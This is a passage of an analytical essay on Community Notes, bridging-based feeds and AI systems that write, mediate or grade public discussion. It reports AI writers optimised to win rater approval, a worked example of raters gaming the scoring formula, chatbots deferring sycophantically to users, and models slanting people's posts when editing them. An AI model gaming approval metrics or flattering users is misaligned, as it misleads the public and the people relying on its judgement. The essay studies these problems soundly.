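### Good notes that arrive late or not at all

Twitter tested the formula on people who weren't in the programme. In a survey in December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by the formula were 41 percent less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84 percent rule, the figure was 22 percent. Twitter used that survey to pick the formula, so the 41 percent result may be partly luck. In a new survey of 15,935 people in April 2022, the reduction was about 26 percent, though that survey also included some notes that scored too low for display.

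The effect didn't differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans, which is what a bridging system should achieve. But nearly 80 percent of Democrats found the notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans, so agreement among volunteers who otherwise disagree doesn't guarantee equal trust among the public. The formula's choices still improved on earlier methods, by about 10 percentage points among Republicans and 3 among Democrats.

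Notes also reduce sharing. In Twitter's randomized tests, people who saw notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or retweet the posts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites two later studies by outside researchers. One found that reposts dropped 46 percent after a note appeared, and the other that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 percent on average. The paper also cites a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, which found 97 percent of them entirely accurate. That is a very high rate, but raters can consult a large body of published evidence on vaccines.

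A note can't reduce sharing that has already happened. If 80 percent of a post's reposts come before the note and the note halves the rest, the total falls by only 10 percent. Truong and colleagues report an average delay of 26 hours for notes published up to January 2025. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found a median time to a verdict of about six hours between September 2025 and March 2026. An average can be much higher than a median if a few notes take days, so these figures don't prove that the system got faster. X has tried to reduce the problem. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, says that X began testing a new way of scoring notes in November 2025 after criticism of the delays. Mehrotra (2026) reported in *X could soon alert you when a post you liked or reposted* that in July 2026 X was also working on alerts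 for people who had liked, replied to or reposted a post that later got a note.

Only 8.3 percent of the notes written up to January 2025 ever appeared. Many of the others may have been wrong or unnecessary, but Truong and colleagues, who cite that figure, also cite a finding that 74 percent of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed it. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the company NewsGuard checked false election claims on X and found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1 percent of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

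### Half of the notes now come from one AI writer

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose notes. Human volunteers still decide which notes appear, using the same formula. By September 2026 the number of new notes shown each day had risen by 86 percent.

Most AI notes come from the Community Writer, a system built by SpaceXAI, the company behind X. In June 2026 it wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of those shown. DiResta (2026) points out in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. X gives these writers no special treatment in scoring, and the Community Writer's code is public. But one company now supplies about half the notes people see, in a system whose appeal was that no single organization wrote them.

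AI notes do well with raters. In R Street's data, X showed 18.0 percent of AI notes and 8.9 percent of human ones. By June 2026, when the Community Writer was attempting far more posts, the counts in Miller and colleagues' paper imply a success rate of about 9 percent, still better than the average for all writers. AI notes also add coverage. Of the posts that displayed a note, 42 percent had no human proposal. Miller and colleagues think this is because people saw the AI note, liked it and felt no need to write another, but it could also be because nobody else had noticed the post.

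These successes depend on predicting what raters will approve of, and SpaceXAI has optimized the writer thoroughly for that. It works in several steps:

1. A model picks out posts on which a note is likely to succeed.
2. Two versions of the chatbot Grok, one of them trained on what raters had found helpful, each write up to three drafts.
3. Another model chooses the best draft from each version.
4. Further models reject drafts that seem unlikely to win approval or that lack good sources.
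5. After publication, the system checks the ratings every minute and can delete a failing note after as few as three.

X rewards this kind of prediction by letting AI writers with higher hit rates write more notes. The hit rate is the number of notes that raters approve minus the number they reject, divided by the total, excluding undecided notes with few ratings. A writer with a hit rate of 10 percent can write up to 50 notes a day, and the limit rises to 500 at 20 percent.

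Rater approval was a fairly good sign of accuracy when volunteers wrote the notes, but it is now also the target of a system that writes thousands of them a month. Goodhart's law gives us reason to check whether approval still indicates accuracy. Miller and colleagues can't tell us, because they judge the notes by raters' verdicts, and the vaccine study dates from 2024, before AI writers joined. An independent audit could draw equal numbers of AI and human notes at random and have fact-checkers judge them without knowing who wrote which. The quota also gives developers a reason to avoid subjects on which the two sides rarely agree, even if people most need corrections there.

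### Can a determined group cheat?

Truong and colleagues tested the formula on simulated ratings, because nobody can observe the motives of real raters. Each simulated note had a true level of helpfulness, so the researchers could count how many good notes the formula failed to publish. They simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters and matched the pattern of ratings to X's data.

Even when every rater was honest, the formula left about 40 percent of the helpful notes unpublished in mild conditions, and over 80 percent when some raters were much more lenient than others. In an earlier test, where every rater judged every note, it missed only 1.3 percent. The main cause of the missed notes is therefore probably a shortage of ratings, which X could reduce by recruiting more raters or directing their attention better.

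The researchers then added raters who deliberately marked good notes as unhelpful. When about 12 percent of raters did this to every good note, the formula published no helpful notes. The filter for bad raters had stopped working because it compares raters with the consensus, which the attackers had changed. A group that attacked only one side's notes needed about 20 percent of raters to remove all the good notes on that side, and notes on the other side were unaffected. If raters were already polarized or chose notes by political side, as few as 5 percent could be enough.

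X's data included more than 1.15 million raters, so five percent would be about 58,000 accounts. Real attackers might need far fewer, because they could concentrate on a few important notes instead of rating at random. Notes effectively need only about ten ratings to pass. The AI writer also deletes failing notes, which could help attackers if a few early hostile ratings were enough to make it withdraw a good one.

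Attackers could also try to get a bad note published. Suppose a supporter of the closure spends months rating notes the way opponents do, until the formula places the account at −1. The account then approves of the insult about the car lobby. One of the two "opponents" who have rated the insult now likes it, so their approval rate rises from 0 to 50 percent. The insult's own term goes from 0.33 to

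(1 + 0.5)/2 − 0.17 = 0.58

and X shows the note. More honest opponents would dilute the effect, and the attacker has to rate sincerely most of the time to pass the filter. But an account that does so looks exactly like a real opponent with an open mind, whose approval the system is designed to reward. Truong and colleagues simulated only attackers who suppress good notes, so they don't show how well this would work.

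There is some evidence that people try to influence Community Notes. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* lists an investigation of a pro-Conservative influence operation on the system.

Defenders can fairly reply that Truong and colleagues could run these tests only because X publishes its code and ratings. Meta and TikTok have adopted the same core formula without offering researchers similar access. In the simulations, an attack on one side cut the share of that side's notes that appeared from about 20 percent to 1 percent. X could detect an attack by watching for such a drop, but it would need an outside way to tell which side a note is on, because the attack also makes the formula's estimates of position less accurate.

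### Truths that one side rejects

The formula can fail even when nobody cheats. Suppose the link to the council's plan is accurate, but opponents of the closure distrust the council so much that they all mark it as unhelpful. The link's own term is then 0.33, the same as the insult's, so the formula can't distinguish a partisan note from a true one that partisans reject. It can also approve a false note if both sides believe it. If everyone in town wrongly thinks that most shoppers drive, a note saying so could pass easily.

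This may explain part of what NewsGuard found before the midterms, when many of the false claims were about issues that already divided the parties, such as voter ID. Slow or missing ratings would have the same result, so we can't tell from the study how much is due to disagreement. The Straits Times also reports that researchers think community fact-checking works best on clear topics.

*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) makes the best argument for accepting this limitation. A correction works only if people see it and believe it, and those who distrust its source may dismiss it however accurate it is. If opponents would ignore the link to the council's plan anyway, leaving it out does little harm. DiResta, who has rated notes since 2022 and now runs an AI writer for election rumours, likewise argues that a correction from the crowd can have a legitimacy that official ones lack. I find this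 convincing for committed partisans. But many readers belong to neither camp, and when other people reject a correction, these readers lose one they might have believed.

The formula can also miss divisions that don't follow its axis. Wojcik and colleagues used one axis because a second reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073, and they expected to add more as the programme grew. The June 2025 code that Truong and colleagues used still had one. If drivers and cyclists disagree about almost everything in town, the axis will separate those two groups. Both might approve of a note that wrongly dismisses wheelchair users' complaints about the closure, and the formula would count that as agreement across a divide. A second axis may barely improve the average prediction but matter a great deal to a minority whose disagreements are rare in the data.

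### From notes to whole feeds

A feed based on cross-group approval would face a harder task than Community Notes. A note makes a specific claim that people can check, and if it doesn't win approval from both sides, the original post is unaffected. Most posts in a feed are opinions, jokes or news, and those that didn't win approval from both sides would lose their audience.

Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen tested such a feed in a miniature social network (*Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, 2024). First, 497 Americans voted on 72 short posts, 12 on each of six topics. Three topics were matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were forecasts that later proved right or wrong, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record.

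Another 995 people then gave their views on each topic from 0 to 100, read three posts about it, and gave their views again. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of five feeds:

- Random: any three posts.
- Engagement: the posts with the most votes, up or down.
- Personalized engagement: the posts with the most upvotes from people of the reader's own political leaning.
- Bridging: the posts whose upvotes were split most evenly between liberals and conservatives.
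- "Intelligence-based": the posts that the other side upvoted and the reader's own side passed over, in the hope of showing people inconvenient facts.

The researchers measured consensus by how much the spread of opinions shrank. For the forecasts, they measured how far the group's average belief and individuals' beliefs were from the outcome. The table gives the chance that a group with the feed named at the top would do better than a group with the feed named on the left, so 50 percent means no difference.

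| Compared with | Bridging: consensus | Intelligence-based: group accuracy | Intelligence-based: individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Personalized engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | – | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | – | – |

The bridging feed produced more consensus than the personalized feed, which most resembles those of commercial platforms, but less than random posts did. Burton and colleagues call this "partial support" for bridging because they had decided in advance that beating any one of the other feeds would count. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), which announced the longer version of the paper, uses the same phrase and adds that neither alternative was best in every situation. The intelligence-based feed led to more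 accurate beliefs than three of the others, but clearly less accurate ones than the plain engagement feed. Participants had rated the plain engagement feed's posts the least civil, so in this experiment more civil posts did not mean more accurate beliefs. People with the personalized feed found their posts the most insightful but ended up with less consensus and less accurate beliefs than people with any other feed.

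These results are limited evidence about bridging in general. The researchers selected posts by how evenly the two sides approved of them, not by how much, so a post with ten upvotes from each side would rank as high as one with a hundred from each. Everyone with the bridging feed also saw the same three posts on each topic, so the result for consensus depends on nine posts. A different nine might have reversed it, and the results varied greatly between topics.

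A bridging feed could also become bland. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues examined 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. A simple bridging formula could bring better-quality sites to the top, but it could also push down links about controversial subjects. Nearly everyone likes a recipe, so it would outrank posts about immigration. The feed would then look harmonious because people had stopped seeing the subjects they disagree about, and writers who wanted an audience would learn to avoid those subjects. In a policy brief for Harvard's Ash Center, Ovadya concedes that bridging "alone is not a silver bullet".

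Milli and colleagues suggest taking the topic into account when a feed ranks posts on many subjects. The platform could, for example, first decide how much of the feed should be about the high street, then use cross-group approval only to choose among posts on that subject. Posts opposing the closure would then compete with posts supporting it instead of with recipes. But the platform would have to define the topics and decide how much space each deserves, and it can't determine either from raters' approval.

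## Can an AI system that joins or mediates a discussion be steered toward these measures?

A ranking formula can only choose among posts that people have already written. An AI system that takes part in a discussion writes some of the text itself, so it can produce whatever a measure rewards. A language model could raise the receptiveness scores on the town's forum by putting "I understand" into every message, without anyone there having to learn that the phrase scores well. The scores would then describe the model's writing and might not show whether people were listening to each other.

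How much this matters depends on whether the system suggests rewordings to someone about to post, drafts a statement for a group, or talks with people directly.

### Suggesting words to a speaker

In the founding experiment, run in October 2022, Argyle, Bail and colleagues paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws and had them chat live by text (*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, 2023). In randomly chosen pairs, one person had an assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. On every other turn, the assistant held back that person's message and offered three alternatives. One restated the partner's point, one affirmed the partner's right to a different view, and one only made the message more polite. The person could send any of these, edit them or keep the original.

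People accepted a suggestion about two thirds of the time. (The paper reports 2,742 suggestions and 1,798 acceptances but only 899 replaced messages, exactly half of 1,798, so both totals may be double what they should be. The rate would be the same.)

The benefits went mainly to the partners of people who had the assistant. After the assistant had stepped in at least once, partners rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher for feeling understood and respected, and scored 2.5 points higher on "democratic reciprocity", the willingness to respect opponents and let them make their case. The gain in reciprocity was about 6 points in chats that lasted for all four planned suggestions, though only 44 percent of participants were in chats that long. People who had the assistant also became more willing to grant reciprocity, but they didn't find the conversation any better. The assistant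 had no effect on participants' views about guns, and the researchers found no lasting effect when they contacted participants again nearly three months later.

These outcomes are people's own answers, so the model did more than raise a text classifier's score. But partners were responding partly to GPT-3. If an assistant restates Ben's point for Anna, the restatement shows Ben that the software processed his message, but not that Anna took it in. Anna still has to read the suggestion before she sends it, which may be why the assisted people also changed a little.

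Kambhatla, Lease and Rajadesingan (2024), in *Promoting Constructive Deliberation*, had GPT-4 rewrite about 2,000 Reddit replies using six strategies, including hedging, gratitude and pointing out common ground. Readers found these rewrites more receptive than both the original replies and rewrites GPT-4 produced when simply told to be receptive. The phrases GPT-4 added most often included "I understand your", "I agree that" and "thank you for". The first two are close to the phrases that the older receptiveness algorithm weights most heavily, so a model can raise that score without being asked to. The study excluded replies with toxicity scores above 0.9 because GPT-4 usually couldn't make them receptive without significantly changing their meaning.

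### Drafting a statement for a group

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a mediator that they named the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher. A group, usually of five people, answers a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The process has five steps:

1. Each person privately writes a short opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements.
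3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and software combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election.
4. People rank the leading drafts and privately criticize the winner.
5. The system writes new drafts that take the criticisms into account, and the group votes again.

Tessler and colleagues trained the system to maximize people's endorsement of its statements. In a test with 439 people, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The mediators were fellow participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, not professionals, and the test did not include a round of criticism. The system's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative. The article's summary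 says these raters also found them fairer, but its results section reports no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, but didn't change in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions. It rose in much the same way when a human mediator's statement won, so the private exchange with a mediator may matter more than the AI.

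Endorsement is clearly vulnerable to Goodhart's law, because a statement can win by being vague or by siding with the majority. The evidence on both points is fairly reassuring. Raters found the statements informative. In an analysis of the text, minority opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first drafts, which matched the minority's average size, and 0.36 after the criticisms. Opinions still moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority.

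A bigger gap is that the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so, like Community Notes, it can produce a false statement that both sides endorse. It can also mispredict how people will vote. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay about the system, warns that language models may misread people who write in non-standard English. Those people would then have less influence over which drafts the group sees, though they could still vote against those drafts.

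Participants never talk to each other in this process. Working in private has an advantage: according to a 2026 version of the essay, they almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. But *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation, and Tessler and colleagues concede that participants may lose the chance to build relationships under their method. A good group statement is therefore weak evidence that the members could handle their next disagreement without the AI.

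*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested AI facilitators in live discussions. Groups of three had five minutes to discuss how to divide real money among three charities. In the main comparison, 675 people took part in one round without a facilitator, one with a facilitator that summarized the discussion, and one with a facilitator that asked questions when it detected problems such as hasty agreement. Neither facilitator significantly increased consensus, although groups already agreed so closely that there was little room for improvement. Participants still preferred having a facilitator.

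Many participants said that the facilitators made the discussion more inclusive. But the spread of speaking turns within groups hardly changed, and people took about 14 turns per round instead of 15. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". That may be a little harsh, since someone who speaks once and hears their point in the summary could reasonably feel more included than someone who speaks five times to no effect. A facilitator could also crowd people out. In a separate comparison of models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an average of 539 words in five minutes, while the three people wrote 116 between them.

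The facilitators also seem to have changed how groups divided the money. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the question-asking facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarizing one. Based on the transcripts, facilitators may have made unusual proposals more influential by repeating them. This was an exploratory finding among nine charities, so it needs another test, but a consensus score would not have shown the change.

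### Talking with people directly

*Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments from early 2025 in which 1,035 Americans chatted with a bot based on GPT-4o-mini. Participants knew it was an AI. For most of them, the bot argued against whichever of their political views was most extreme, on subjects such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine. One version was blunt, while another used receptive language and practised "active listening", mostly by asking questions. A control group had a pleasant chat about firefighters.

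The table compares the listening bot with the other two, in standard deviations. A positive figure means the listening bot did better.

| Outcome | Compared with firefighter chat | Compared with blunt bot |
|---|---|---|
| Less extreme opinion on the issue | 0.27 | about 0 |
| Warmth toward people who disagree | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Better opinion of their character | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Participant's own receptive language | 0.49 | 0.61 |

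The bots' instructions raised their receptiveness scores by 2.4 to 4.1 standard deviations, while warmth toward opponents rose by 0.23 to 0.55. An AI developer could therefore greatly improve a bot's receptiveness score while only slightly improving how people feel about each other. A third version of the bot, which was receptive but asked no extra questions, did no better than the firefighter chat on either measure of feeling. It also didn't differ clearly from the listening bot, so the experiment can't show whether the extra questions mattered.

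The blunt bot made people's opinions more moderate by as much as the listening bot did. Both always argued against the participant, so the change looks like ordinary persuasion rather than a result of feeling heard. People who had talked with the listening bot didn't keep using receptive language. When they replied to another person on a new topic, they scored no higher than the control group. They did report being more willing than the blunt bot's group to talk to someone who disagreed with them.

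### Courtesy and deference

A chatbot built to sound receptive may also become more likely to agree. Developers try to prevent this kind of sycophancy, but some of their measures of it are based on the same behaviour that makes someone receptive.

Suppose Anna tells a chatbot that she accused Ben of not caring about disabled people, and asks whether she was wrong. The bot could reply, "I understand why the closure worries you, but I think you were wrong to accuse Ben," or "I understand why the closure worries you, and you were right to confront him." Both replies are courteous, but only the second defers to Anna if the bot would have told a stranger describing the same quarrel that she was wrong.

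Isley and colleagues tested whether common measures can distinguish receptiveness from sycophancy. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing cases where the top comment said they were. They scored replies for "social sycophancy" by counting four signs: validating the user, being indirect, accepting the user's framing and being more positive than a comparison reply. They measured receptiveness with their own language-model scorer, which matches human ratings better than the older algorithm.

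Among replies that told the poster they were in the wrong, receptiveness and sycophancy scores had a correlation of 0.64. To test whether receptive wording caused the higher sycophancy scores, Isley and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite the human comments more receptively without changing their verdicts. Receptiveness rose by 1.5 standard deviations and sycophancy scores rose sharply, although the verdict stayed the same in 97.9 percent of cases. The sycophancy measures therefore fail a test of discriminant validity, because receptive wording raises the scores even when the verdict is unchanged.

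The courtesy seems worth keeping. In a further experiment, 200 people compared original replies with receptive rewrites. They rated the rewritten human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the result held among those who agreed that the poster was in the wrong. Rewriting the models' replies raised ratings by only 0.13 points, probably because those replies were already courteous. Participants also expected posters to be more likely to listen to the rewrites, but the experiment didn't test this. A rewrite can still make the fault sound smaller while keeping the verdict, and checking only the verdict wouldn't catch that.

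Isley and colleagues measured real deference differently. They gave each model the same story twice, once as told by the user and once in the third person, and compared how much blame it assigned. The score is

D = 0.5 + (L − H)/2

where L is the share of cases in which the model was more lenient when the user told the story, and H is the share in which it was harsher. A score of 0.5 means no overall tilt. A score of 0.56 means that L exceeded H by 12 percentage points.

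They then tried two ways of making models more receptive. In one, they told the model to be receptive. In the other, the model wrote its answer and then revised the tone without changing its original judgement.

| Deference score | Ordinary reply | Told to be receptive | Judgement first, then tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

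The plain instruction made both models take the user's side more often. Under the two-step method, receptiveness rose by 1.4 standard deviations for Claude and 2.1 for Gemini, and deference hardly changed.

A developer who rewards only receptive language may therefore get a model that is too quick to absolve people like Anna. Penalizing social sycophancy may instead train a model to stop saying "I understand why the closure worries you", even though its judgement was sound. Isley and colleagues changed instructions rather than training, but they cite research by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warmer also made them more likely to affirm users' false beliefs.

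The two-step method is a promising remedy, but the evidence comes from two models giving moral advice. It also protects only the model's initial judgement, so if that judgement is slanted, the response will be more polite but still slanted.

### Even-handedness and the range of views

A model's slant matters because talking with it can change people's views. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment in which about six minutes of conversation with a chatbot trained to favour Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale.

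The simplest test of even-handedness is to ask a model for its opinions. Researchers can also change the user's stated politics and check whether the answer changes. Both tests are necessary, because a model that told liberals and conservatives what each wanted to hear could look balanced on average.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model edits someone else's opinion, which neither earlier test covers. They asked nine language models from five families to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Five classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). When Google's Gemma 3 was asked to improve posts, it moved them toward "in favour" on every topic except atheism, and the other families mostly showed similar patterns.

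The paper opens with an imagined example of such an edit, in which "AI might be a useful tool" for education becomes "Let's embrace the potential of AI". The edit removes the hedge and turns a mild opinion into a strong one. Some of the measured shift could be in tone, if the classifiers score enthusiasm as support. When the researchers told the models to take a conservative viewpoint, the shift in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed, so the scores do respond to opinion, but tone may still affect them.

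The models' stated opinions correlated only moderately (0.41) with how they edited posts. They expressed favourable opinions of atheism but edited posts against it, which a developer who tested only stated opinions would have missed.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled how such edits could spread. In their simplest version, an edited post expresses the opinion mx + (1 − m)ν, where x is the writer's own opinion, m is how much of it survives, and ν is the opinion toward which the software pulls. People combine what they read with the opinion they started with, x₀, to which they give weight λ. If everyone is alike, opinion settles where

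x = λx₀ + (1 − λ)[mx + (1 − m)ν]

Suppose that everyone in town starts with an opinion of 0.5 on closing the high street, and that software pulls posts one tenth of the way toward 1. The first edit moves a post to 0.55. If people give only 20 percent of the weight to their original opinion, the town ends up at 0.64, a shift nearly three times as large as the first edit. If they give it 50 percent, the town ends up at 0.545, a shift slightly smaller than the first edit. So the network can amplify the software's bias, but not if people give enough weight to their original opinions. The example assumes that everyone uses the software for every post.

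Software without this bias could still narrow the range of views. If it pulled every post one tenth of the way toward 0.5, posts at 0.2 and 0.8 would move to 0.23 and 0.77. The average would stay at 0.5, and so would the number of posts on each side, so an entropy score based on those two categories wouldn't change. But the distance between the posts would shrink from 0.6 to 0.54, and would shrink again with each further edit. A company that wants to know whether its writing tool narrows debate has to compare the spread of opinions and arguments before and after editing, as well as the average.

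Platforms have some control over how these AI systems behave through the instructions they give them. Tsirtsis and colleagues followed X's published instructions for its "Explain this post" feature, in which the chatbot Grok adds context to people's posts. On abortion, Grok produced supportive context more often for pro-life posts than for pro-choice ones, and the researchers traced the difference to one guideline in the instructions. X could presumably correct this by rewording that guideline, but a company could just as easily introduce a slant deliberately.

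### When the same kind of model writes and grades

Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* that using AI to assess a discussion has both promise and difficulties when AI systems also produce much of the text. They assigned 1,173 Americans to groups of three to discuss a policy such as work requirements for Medicaid. For seven minutes beforehand, some people talked with an AI partner that asked about their reasons, their assumptions and how an opponent might think. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, or watched an unrelated video.

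The AI took no part in the group discussions, so people wrote their own messages. Groups that prepared with the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on an adapted Discourse Quality Index than groups that watched the video, and 0.27 higher than groups that prepared alone. The benefit appeared in groups whose members disagreed from the start. *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, also found that this kind of questioning dialogue with an AI moderated extreme positions on a gun policy more than reflective writing did.

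But Google's Gemma 4 both coached the participants and graded their discussions. If it favours a certain way of arguing, it could have encouraged that style in the coaching and then rewarded it in the grading. The researchers compared its grades with those of another Google model and had people check 108 messages. If the messages were evenly spread, that is only about 36 for each kind of preparation, probably too few to reveal a slight leniency toward coached participants. Even slight leniency could matter, because the effect is only 0.31. Human coders could settle the question by grading whole discussions without knowing how anyone had prepared.

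Isley and colleagues face a milder version of the problem, because one GPT-5.6 model wrote the receptive replies and another scored them. Their 200 human judges provide an independent check on whether the rewrites were better. Using a grader from a different company helps less than expected, since Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different families tend to shift opinions in similar directions. If two models share a blind spot, they will agree there, and that agreement can be mistaken for reliability.

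The more of a discussion a model writes, the less the text reveals about the people in it. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because existing AI mediators still require participants to read, write and come back. This would save a lot of time, and the transcripts could score very well for reasoning, civility and receptiveness. But those scores would describe an exchange between machines, and Anna and Ben might learn nothing new about each other's reasons.

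Researchers can remove the AI and then test whether the participants themselves have changed. They can ask participants to explain an opponent's view in their own words, or to answer a new opponent without help, and have human readers judge the responses. Hruschka and Appel had participants answer a new opponent without help and used software to score the replies. The participants' extra receptiveness disappeared in this test.
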